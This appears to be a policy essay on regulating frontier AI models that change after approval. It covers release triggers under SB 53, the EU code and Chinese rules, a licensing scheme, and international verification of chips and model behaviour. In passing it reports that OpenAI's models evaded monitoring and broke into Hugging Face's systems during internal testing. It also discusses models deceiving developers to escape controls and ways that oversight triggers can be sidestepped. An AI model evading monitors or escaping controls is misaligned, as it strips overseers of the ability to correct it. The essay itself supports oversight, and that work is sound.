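Banking offers a more encouraging precedent. Inspectors from the European Central Bank examine large banks across the euro area, including some that are very important to their home countries. The bank under inspection must give them a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. However, euro-area countries share a currency, a body of law and a court, and the United States and China share none of these. Neither is likely to let the other's citizens work inside its leading AI developers soon.

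*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes level 4 partly for agreements between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams with security clearances would rely heavily on technical checks of computing hardware, so that less would depend on trusting individuals. Even on the paper's optimistic timetable, level 4 would not be ready before late 2027.

For the next few years, the realistic arrangement is for national supervisors to work inside the companies while the agency checks the supervisors. Banking already works roughly this way, since national authorities apply standards agreed by an international committee in Basel.

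Silicon Valley Bank shows how such a check could go wrong. An international auditor who visited the Federal Reserve in 2022 would have found trained staff, regular examinations and largely accurate warnings. The auditor would have seen the danger only by asking how long the warnings had stayed open. An AI agency should therefore ask each national supervisor for a log of serious findings that records when each was made, when the repair was due, when it was completed and who extended any deadline. The log could leave out technical details. If one country's developers usually fixed serious faults within 20 days and another's took 200, the agency would know to question the second country first.

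A lenient supervisor could make its log look clean by recording few findings. To check for this, the agency could send observers to the supervisor's own meetings, which would reveal fewer secrets than stationing them at the developer. The two governments could agree on observers from a third country that both trust.

These checks would probably expose a careless or slow supervisor. They would work much less well if a government deliberately protected its own developer, because the supervisor would then control both the log and what the observers heard. An agency that suspected this would need evidence that had not come through that government.

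## Controls triggered by release and other events

Few developers host supervisors or evaluators yet, and an international AI agency would struggle to place its own staff inside them. Most existing AI rules rely on something easier, a duty that starts when a defined event occurs, usually the release of a model. In the strictest version, a developer may not release the model until a regulator approves it.

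American drug regulators gained the power to block new drugs before sale after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people while the FDA's inspectors and chemists tracked down the shipments. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

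### A type certificate for models

In *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador designed an approval system for frontier models based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal regulator would oversee any model a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ calculations. No model had passed that threshold when Salvador wrote. The developer would need the regulator's consent before training the model and again before releasing it.

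To get permission to train, the developer would describe the model's design and data, its training timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It would also forecast the model's abilities at several points during training. Developers routinely save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which they can test. If the results fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its forecast, and the regulator could demand tighter security or pause the training. Salvador suggests, for example, that the regulator might pause training if a model matched the best existing ones when only a third of its training was complete.

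Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because a developer that forecasts too high has to take precautions it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low risks a pause. This works only if the checkpoint tests are good, since a weak test can make a low forecast look correct.

While the model trains, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each. Aviation rules are very specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the unusual features of the Airbus A380. Salvador wanted requirements for AI to be similarly testable, but warned that a list of precise requirements could leave out something important and still look reassuring. The paper doesn't provide such a list, which is the hardest part of the scheme to fill in.

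After training, the developer would run the experiments. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. If the developer fine-tuned the model at this stage, it would have to repeat a large share of the tests. Approval would come with a "deployment card" listing the permitted uses and required precautions, and any other deployment would be illegal.

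Certificates would not need regular renewal, but oversight would continue after they were issued. The regulator and the developer would periodically retest the model with the latest methods for drawing out its abilities. The developer would report incidents and near misses, and inspectors would make more frequent visits for riskier models. A developer that planned to fine-tune a released model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator. The model would normally stay in use while testers repeated some of the experiments.

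The objection that a developer can change a model after approval therefore applies less to this scheme than to a one-time certificate. The scheme handles changes outside the model less well, because it regulates the model and not the systems others build on it. If a customer connected the model to new tools, the regulator might not learn what the combination could do until the next periodic test.

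*Certified Safe* also assumed that developers release a new generation every one or two years. OpenAI released at least three between July and mid-November 2026. A regulator that took a few months to approve each model would have had several applications from one developer open at once. The threshold is also less reliable now, because more efficient training can keep a leading model below 10²⁶ calculations. Salvador expected this problem and would let the regulator include smaller models with unusual designs, which makes the rule harder to evade but less predictable.

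Approval works well for drugs partly because a pill's ingredients stay the same after the trial and doctors prescribe it for known conditions. Neither is true of a general-purpose model. But Salvador pointed out that there are few frontier models, that developers build them in similar stages, and that developers know much more about their models than the government does. These points support requiring approval for major new models, but not for every weekly update, which a change plan could cover with less work.

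### From voluntary review to a licence

The United States began with voluntary reviews. A June 2026 executive order created a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order did not empower the government to approve or block a release.

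Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary. The White House settled the rules in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Only large companies had read them, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, saw this as an advantage for established firms. Secrecy is especially harmful when a rule depends on a trigger, because a developer that cannot read the trigger's definition doesn't know whether its next model meets it.

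Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the administration's voluntary review already works much like approval, perhaps because developers don't want to release a model over the government's objections. A law would at least make the criteria public and give developers a formal decision to appeal against.

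The bill would tie approval to release, whereas the rival SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a developer used a model internally.

A check before release also needs a rule for what happens when the evaluator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every frontier model before the deadline.

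Under the opposite default, developers would have to wait until the evaluator finished. This would give them a strong reason to want the evaluator well staffed, but it would also let a slow or hostile regulator hold back a safe model indefinitely. A workable compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and then require a decision.

Voluntary tests can be much shorter than 30 days. AISI spent four days in November 2026 running simulated attacks using GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published the results on 1 December, when customers were already using the model. AISI had deep enough access to learn a good deal about the model's abilities, but it is not a regulator and could not have delayed the release.

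The companies in the White House accord have also accepted deadlines at the end of December for hiring auditors and in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reports. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and none of these dates depends on when a company changes a model.

### What existing laws attach duties to

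California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their models but not to get approval for them. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, developers must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

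SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind it, which is that legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say. A year after it passed, California still had to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

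New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its framework duties are close to California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits follow a fixed schedule, while most of the other duties are triggered by events.

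A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would largely copy state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, finds that it repeats the requirements to review the framework annually and publish changes within 30 days. It would also require a report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

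A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it must assess a model fully before release and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their earlier argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If developers plan the change themselves, they must finish updating the report before users get the new version. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

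China's rules depend on whether a service reaches the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials test large models before launch, so filing works much like approval. Under the supporting technical standard, providers should repeat their own assessment after an important update. The assessments look mainly for illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination and similar faults, so passing is little evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

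| Rule | What it covers | Duty at release | Time to report incidents | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for large developers | Publish a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly review of the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a similar report | 72 hours | Yearly review of the framework |
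| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess the model and send a report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Updated report every six months for the most capable models |
| China's filing rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file | Promptly, for illegal content | None for the filing |

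### Triggers that developers choose

Developers' own safety frameworks use more varied triggers. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models for dangerous abilities after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts gains from better training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Combining the two triggers is sensible because a developer can greatly improve a model after its main training run with little additional computation.

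The results of an assessment can trigger further duties. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. This kind of trigger is more closely tied to the danger than one based on computing power, but it works only if the developer runs a good test in time.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in deployment, such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if they make the earlier assessment unreliable. Anthropic's February 2026 version relies more on regular reporting, with risk reports every three to six months.

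California's law gives these promises some legal weight, because a large developer must comply with its published framework. But the developer wrote the triggers and can rewrite them. A company that found testing every six months inconvenient could change to yearly testing and publish its reasons within 30 days.

### Six changes under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and offers it as a hosted service in California, the EU and China. The table shows what each set of rules would probably require as the developer changes the model, assuming the developer has signed the EU code. It also includes Salvador's scheme for comparison.

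| Event | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | China's filing rules | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It releases the new model | Publish a report | Notify, assess and report | Pass an assessment and file | Approval before training and before release |
| It fine-tunes the model for customer service | Report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Update the report first if the old safety argument no longer holds | New self-assessment if the update is important | Clear duty to notify only if the purpose is safety |
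| It loosens a filter against weapons requests | Illegal if its framework promises the filter, otherwise perhaps nothing | Same as for the fine-tune | Same as for the fine-tune | Illegal if the deployment card requires the filter |
| It connects email and a tool for running code | Perhaps nothing | Same as for the fine-tune | Unclear | Depends on the card, with periodic tests as a backstop |
| It uses a new model only in-house | Send risk summaries to the state | Mostly exempt | Exempt | Approval before training |
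| It publishes the weights of the hosted model | Perhaps nothing, because the model is not new | Update the report first if the old safety argument no longer holds | Applies to anyone who offers a public service with them | Approval first |

All four sets of rules cover the first event. California's approach is weakest where the developer changes something around the model, such as a filter. The developer could argue that loosening the filter does not modify the model. Even if its published framework promises the filter, the developer could revise the framework and explain why afterwards.

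The EU code covers the most kinds of change because it is triggered whenever a safety argument no longer holds, whatever the cause. In principle this is the best definition of a material change, since it concerns the evidence behind the earlier decision rather than the size of the update. But the developer decides whether its argument still holds, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows that a developer can get this wrong in good faith. Outsiders should therefore check a sample of the changes the developer did not report.

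The most worrying gap arises when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts. A rule that covers only new or modified models may not apply, because the weights may be unchanged. Yet by publishing them, the developer gives up its filters and its power to withdraw the model. Any law on frontier models should list publication of weights as a separate trigger.

Customers who modify a model create a further gap. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

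### Small steps and vague definitions

A developer can avoid a trigger, sometimes unintentionally, by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose it must test any model that uses at least four times as much computing power as the previous one. Three successive models, each using three times the computing power of the one before, would bring a 27-fold increase without a test. The remedy, as with a change plan, is to compare each model with the last one tested. The second model would then trigger a test, at nine times the original computing power.

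Comparing a system with its last tested version works less well when the changes are of different kinds. A new tool, a looser filter and a little more computing power per answer may each fall below its own threshold, and a regulator has no common unit for adding them up. A scheduled test of the whole system is the simplest safeguard, so the six-monthly report in the EU code is useful even though most of the code's other duties depend on events. However, the exception for unchanged models is risky if a developer counts only changes to the weights.

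Someone must also decide what counts as a substantial change. SB 53 leaves much of this to developers, whose frameworks must explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also requires reports on substantially modified models, would leave the definition to the regulator, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on LessWrong. An earlier version of the bill also included an annual independent audit of whether the developer had followed its framework, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

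A developer's definition of the changes that trigger controls is likely to be too lenient, and a regulator may take years to write one. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. An AI regulator could avoid a similar delay by starting with a rough list of changes that always trigger controls, such as removing a filter or adding a tool that can run code, and refining it as cases come in.

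Incidents can also trigger controls, and small differences in wording determine which ones count. The sponsor of SB 53 in the California Senate gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples, but the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. FPF notes that the federal draft drops the requirement of actual harm but also omits deception.

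In July 2026, OpenAI's models evaded monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody died or was injured, so in California the duty to report would probably depend on whether the evasion counted as deception. Under the federal draft, a regulator could look at the loss of control itself. A good law would include both triggers, because a near miss is often the best warning an overseer will get.

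### Before release

The models in that incident were in internal testing, so approval before public release would have come too late. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked for more examination of models by independent auditors, whom developers could not refuse, before both internal and external deployment.

California's law partly addresses the internal use of models. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of that use, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. Even on the three-month schedule, a developer could start using a powerful new model the day after it sent a summary, and the state might not hear about it for almost 13 weeks.

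Release is easy to define as an event because outsiders can see it. Internal use is harder to define because it grows gradually, from a few researchers testing a checkpoint to thousands of AI agents working on the company's code. SB 53 requires developers to review their safeguards when they decide to use a model "extensively" in-house, a term that is open to interpretation. A regulator could choose clearer events, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person's approval or gets access to the systems that monitor it. The company's access records would show when these events happened.

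A trigger before training, as in *Certified Safe*, would come earlier still. The regulator would learn that a powerful model was coming and could check security before the model existed and could be stolen. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so permission to train should not count as permission to use the result. Salvador listed unsanctioned internal deployment among the main difficulties of the scheme, since a developer could start using the model as soon as training ended without telling anyone.

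### Why published weights need a prior check

The case for approval before release is much stronger for published weights than for hosted models. Suppose a dangerous model does $100 million of harm a year. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after four weeks, the harm comes to about $8 million. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the harm comes to $500 million.

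Now suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous and that a review before release finds half of the dangerous ones. The review then prevents an average of about $200,000 of harm for each hosted model and $12.5 million for each model with published weights. If a full review costs $2 million, it is easily worthwhile before publication but not before a hosted release. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator with few evaluators should first assign those evaluators to developers that plan to publish weights. A hosted model that could cause a catastrophe within days would also justify a full review.

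The review also has to cover more than the file the developer submits. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's trained refusals, so testers should do the same and measure the model's abilities without them. *Certified Safe* similarly advises testers to consider fine-tuning a model to draw out its abilities if its developer plans an open release. For published weights, approval should depend mainly on what the model can do and very little on its safeguards.

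Better tools and methods may make published weights more dangerous a year later, when the regulator can no longer reverse its decision. The regulator should therefore approve publication only if the model falls well short of the dangerous level in tests with the best tools available. A cautious developer could also release the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights some months later if no serious problem had appeared. Outside researchers would wait longer for the weights, but the regulator would have evidence from real use before the decision became permanent.

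If one country refuses approval to publish a model's weights and another grants it, people in both can download them. Most other release rules can differ between countries without undermining one another, because a provider can withhold a hosted service from one market or change its filters there. If the members of an international AI agency can agree on only one common trigger, they should therefore choose the publication of weights.

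## What an agency could verify across borders

A shared rule on publishing weights is of little use if states cannot tell whether others enforce it. National regulators could supply much of the evidence, but governments that distrust one another would want an international AI agency to verify some facts itself. It could check where AI chips are, what kinds of computation they run, and how the resulting models behave. Engineers have made the most progress on locating chips and the least on verifying behaviour.

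### Where the chips are

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the supply chain for these chips with the one for nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear-related equipment covered by the main export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This comparison is fairer than Brundage's and supports the same conclusion.

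An agency could therefore register chips as they leave the factory. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Finding the data centres that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only large sites and accounts for 15% of the chips.

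The agency could check a chip's location remotely by timing the chip's replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and estimates that governments could introduce it in about a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The paper estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks can run almost continuously, but only after the owner has installed and connected the chips.

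On-site inspection is the established method. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register and confirm that the chips work. Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk sites and for suspicious results from remote checks. Asking an owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours would take less staff time. It would disrupt data centres very little, since they already swap out faulty chips. In one study, about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 chips needed replacing each year.

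A register covers only declared chips. Satellites can help find undeclared ones, because a site with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, image-recognition software found every sampled data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The study is too small to establish the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the agency also tracked every new chip, it would need a thorough search mainly when a state joined, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

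### What the chips are doing

The same chips can answer users' questions and train a new model on the same day. Electricity use is the simplest clue to which they are doing, because large training runs draw high, steady power. For example, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, a constant load of 150 kilowatts.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection. But climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar to AI workloads on a meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

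Combining several signals is more informative. Software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the operator cooperated. But if training runs are rare, many of its alarms would be false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs a day are training runs, and that the software classifies about 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs, so five in six alarms would be false. An agency could use such software to decide which jobs to ask about, but not to accuse a state of breaking an agreement.

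Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that slow cables would let chips run existing models but not train large new ones. This would make verification easier, because cables change much less often than workloads.

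The most ambitious monitoring design would record all traffic in and out of a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on the cables between the site and the outside world. The process would have four steps:

1. The device computes a fingerprint of each batch of data. This is a short code that anyone with the data can recompute, but that nobody can turn back into the data.
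2. The agency receives the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the agency picks fingerprints at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that the result has the same fingerprint.

Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment does without having to trust its processors. A random check of 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if an operator misreported one in 1,000, however many records there were.

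The storage costs look manageable. Cankaya and colleagues considered a site with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Under pessimistic assumptions, the agency would store 200 petabytes of fingerprints a year and the operator would store 1,260 petabytes of data. Disks for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

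All these figures are calculations. Cankaya and colleagues mention only one test, a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment at full speed, so speed may not be a serious obstacle, but the complete design still needs a trial. The site would also need physical monitoring to ensure that all traffic passed through the device.

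This design combines continuous recording with occasional checks, so an inspector in March could examine what the data centre did in January. It could also help with the Monday-and-Friday problem. If a provider claimed to be running Monday's version of a model but answered users with Friday's, rerunning Monday's version should produce answers that differ from the recorded ones. This check requires that rerunning the same model reproduce its original answers exactly, but at present tiny rounding differences can change a model's output. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software meant to remove these differences with little loss of speed.

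A meter on each chip could also count its calculations and sign the total with a secret key, so that an agency could check remotely whether a training run had exceeded a limit. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to give foreign inspectors totals they can trust.

Ansari concluded that secure meters still need research and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. The review also includes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take four more years to spread widely. If chip makers started now, the chips would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

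| Method | Timing | Tested performance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | At intervals or on demand | Long use in other fields | Ready |
| Timing a chip's replies | Almost continuous | Rudimentary version for the H100 | About a year |
| Satellite images | At intervals | Found all sampled sites above 10 megawatts | Ready for large sites |
| Power monitoring | Continuous | No published rate of false alarms | Ready for coarse detection |
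| Software that recognises training | Continuous | 95% accuracy | Ready where operators cooperate |
| Traffic fingerprints | Continuous recording, sampled checks | Slow software simulation | Needs a full trial |
| Meters on chips | Continuous | No working prototype | Five and a half to eight years until wide use |

### How a model behaves

No instrument can measure how safely a model behaves, so evaluators have to give it tasks and study its answers, or read records of what it has done for others. Britain's AISI warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have significant limitations (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI's leaders wrote in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human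 Oversight*, 2026).

The arithmetic of sampling is the same for behaviour as for traffic. If a model answers one request in 1,000 dangerously, 3,200 random requests have a 96% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. Choosing the requests is harder, because an inspector can draw a random sample from a complete list of last year's traffic but has no list of what users will ask next month. A finding about behaviour may also be wrong as soon as the developer changes the model, whereas a finding about last year's traffic remains true.

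Rare faults add up when many people use a model. If evaluators try 3,000 representative requests and see no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

Developers can monitor live use continuously, and many already scan requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how comprehensive this scanning is. Even perfect records would cover only what users had asked so far, so they would not show an ability that nobody had tried to use.

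An agency should therefore monitor chips and their use continuously, and test a model's behaviour again after every material change. The stock of chips in a building changes slowly, and instruments can track it between visits. What the chips are used for can change within hours, but it affects power use and network traffic, which instruments can also record. A model's behaviour can change as soon as someone rewrites its standing instructions, and the change may go unnoticed until someone asks the model the right question.

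### Timing in the main proposals

Belfield's International AI Agency would develop in five phases, ending with trial inspections of data centres. Government institutes would first test frontier models, then build a network for sharing methods and results. Governments would then agree on safety standards at summits. The agency would start monitoring compliance only in the fourth phase, at first by checking that companies had published what they promised, and later by trying out remote checks on computing.

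The order reflects the politics of inspection. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections 13 years after its founding, and Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The order is less convincing on technical grounds, because on-site inspection is ready and most of the remote checks are not.

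Belfield expected monitoring to be a light burden because developers made big advances only every one to two years. That assumption is out of date, like the similar one in *Certified Safe*. Belfield's proposed incentive to join the agency is less dated. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed to meet the agency's standards. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

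Under the more drastic draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Under the proposal, states would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing before it began. The agency could approve small changes to the run in advance, much as the FDA does with change plans for medical software.

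Between these events, states would accept continuous on-site verification of how they used their chips. The agency could choose from inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, meters on chips, and reruns of declared work. If it still could not tell whether a facility was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This strict default would give operators a good reason to make their work easy to verify.

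Scher and colleagues cite the missile plant inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For 13 years, the treaty allowed inspectors to continuously monitor the perimeter and gates of designated plants that had produced the banned missiles. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry one, but they could not enter the plants.

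Inspectors could monitor missiles by watching the gates because missiles are too big to leave unnoticed. Measurements from outside a data centre give only clues about the work inside, so Scher and colleagues think verification would probably also need equipment or inspectors inside. The traffic recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues is the closest digital equivalent to the guarded gate, because it checks what leaves without showing foreign inspectors the contents.

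Koopmanschap and Barten compared the November 2025 draft with seven other proposals. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects a violation. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and four require approval before training. Most of the designs therefore combine visits with standing monitoring. The comparison has no category for tests of a finished model, because it covers only control of hardware. An agency that adopted just these measures would know a lot about chips but very little about model updates.

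### Better algorithms and small updates

Better algorithms reduce the need for large sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites can find a site with 100,000 chips, but one with 11,000 would be close to the limit of what they can detect, and they would probably miss one with 1,200.

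Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. AI may now be speeding up this research. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The draft agreement deals with this by restricting research into better algorithms, a restriction that Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. An agency that allowed such research would have to lower its thresholds regularly and watch more and more sites. Monitoring large data centres would still help it spot the most expensive new models, but would be much less useful for containing an ability that had been new three years earlier.

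Fine-tuning is a more immediate problem. According to Ansari, it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Even under the strict November 2025 draft, developers would not have to report a run below 10²² calculations. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of about that size in a week, and much smaller runs can still alter a model's behaviour. Other changes, such as loosening a filter or connecting the model to email, involve no training, so they would not show up on a data centre's power meter.

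Facility monitoring therefore cannot replace duties to report changes or supervisors who check those reports, but it can help reveal an undeclared model, the kind of omission that inspectors missed in Iraq. If an AI agency saw that a data centre had spent three months on a large training run but no developer had submitted a new model, it would know to ask what the run had produced.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

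In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for nuclear-style control of AI, just before a week of UN meetings that AFP expected AI to dominate. That month, Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI. He presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

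On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). "Independent safety checks" could mean anything from a week of testing to a resident team of evaluators. To cover models that change after approval, the compact will have to specify what triggers a new check and who carries it out.

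Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belfield's plan instead starts with domestic rules that an agency can later harmonise and monitor. Seeking agreement first may help prevent countries from undercutting one another, but it delays the national laws that an agency would audit.

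Some doubt that the leading powers would accept any verification. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, US Vice President JD Vance answered a question about pausing dangerous AI development by saying he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Belfield thought that rivalry and fears of espionage made an agency of American allies that excluded China more likely. Such an agency might still raise standards among its members, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

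Sovereignty is another objection. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing countries switch those chips off remotely. The IAEA works with states' consent and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. The sovereignty objection is strong against remote off-switches but much weaker against a register or location checks, which only provide information.

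Inspectors could verify training more easily than finished models. Critics object that software is too intangible to inspect, but Belfield replied that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which governments can see. The objection is largely right once the model has been trained, because its weights fit in a file.

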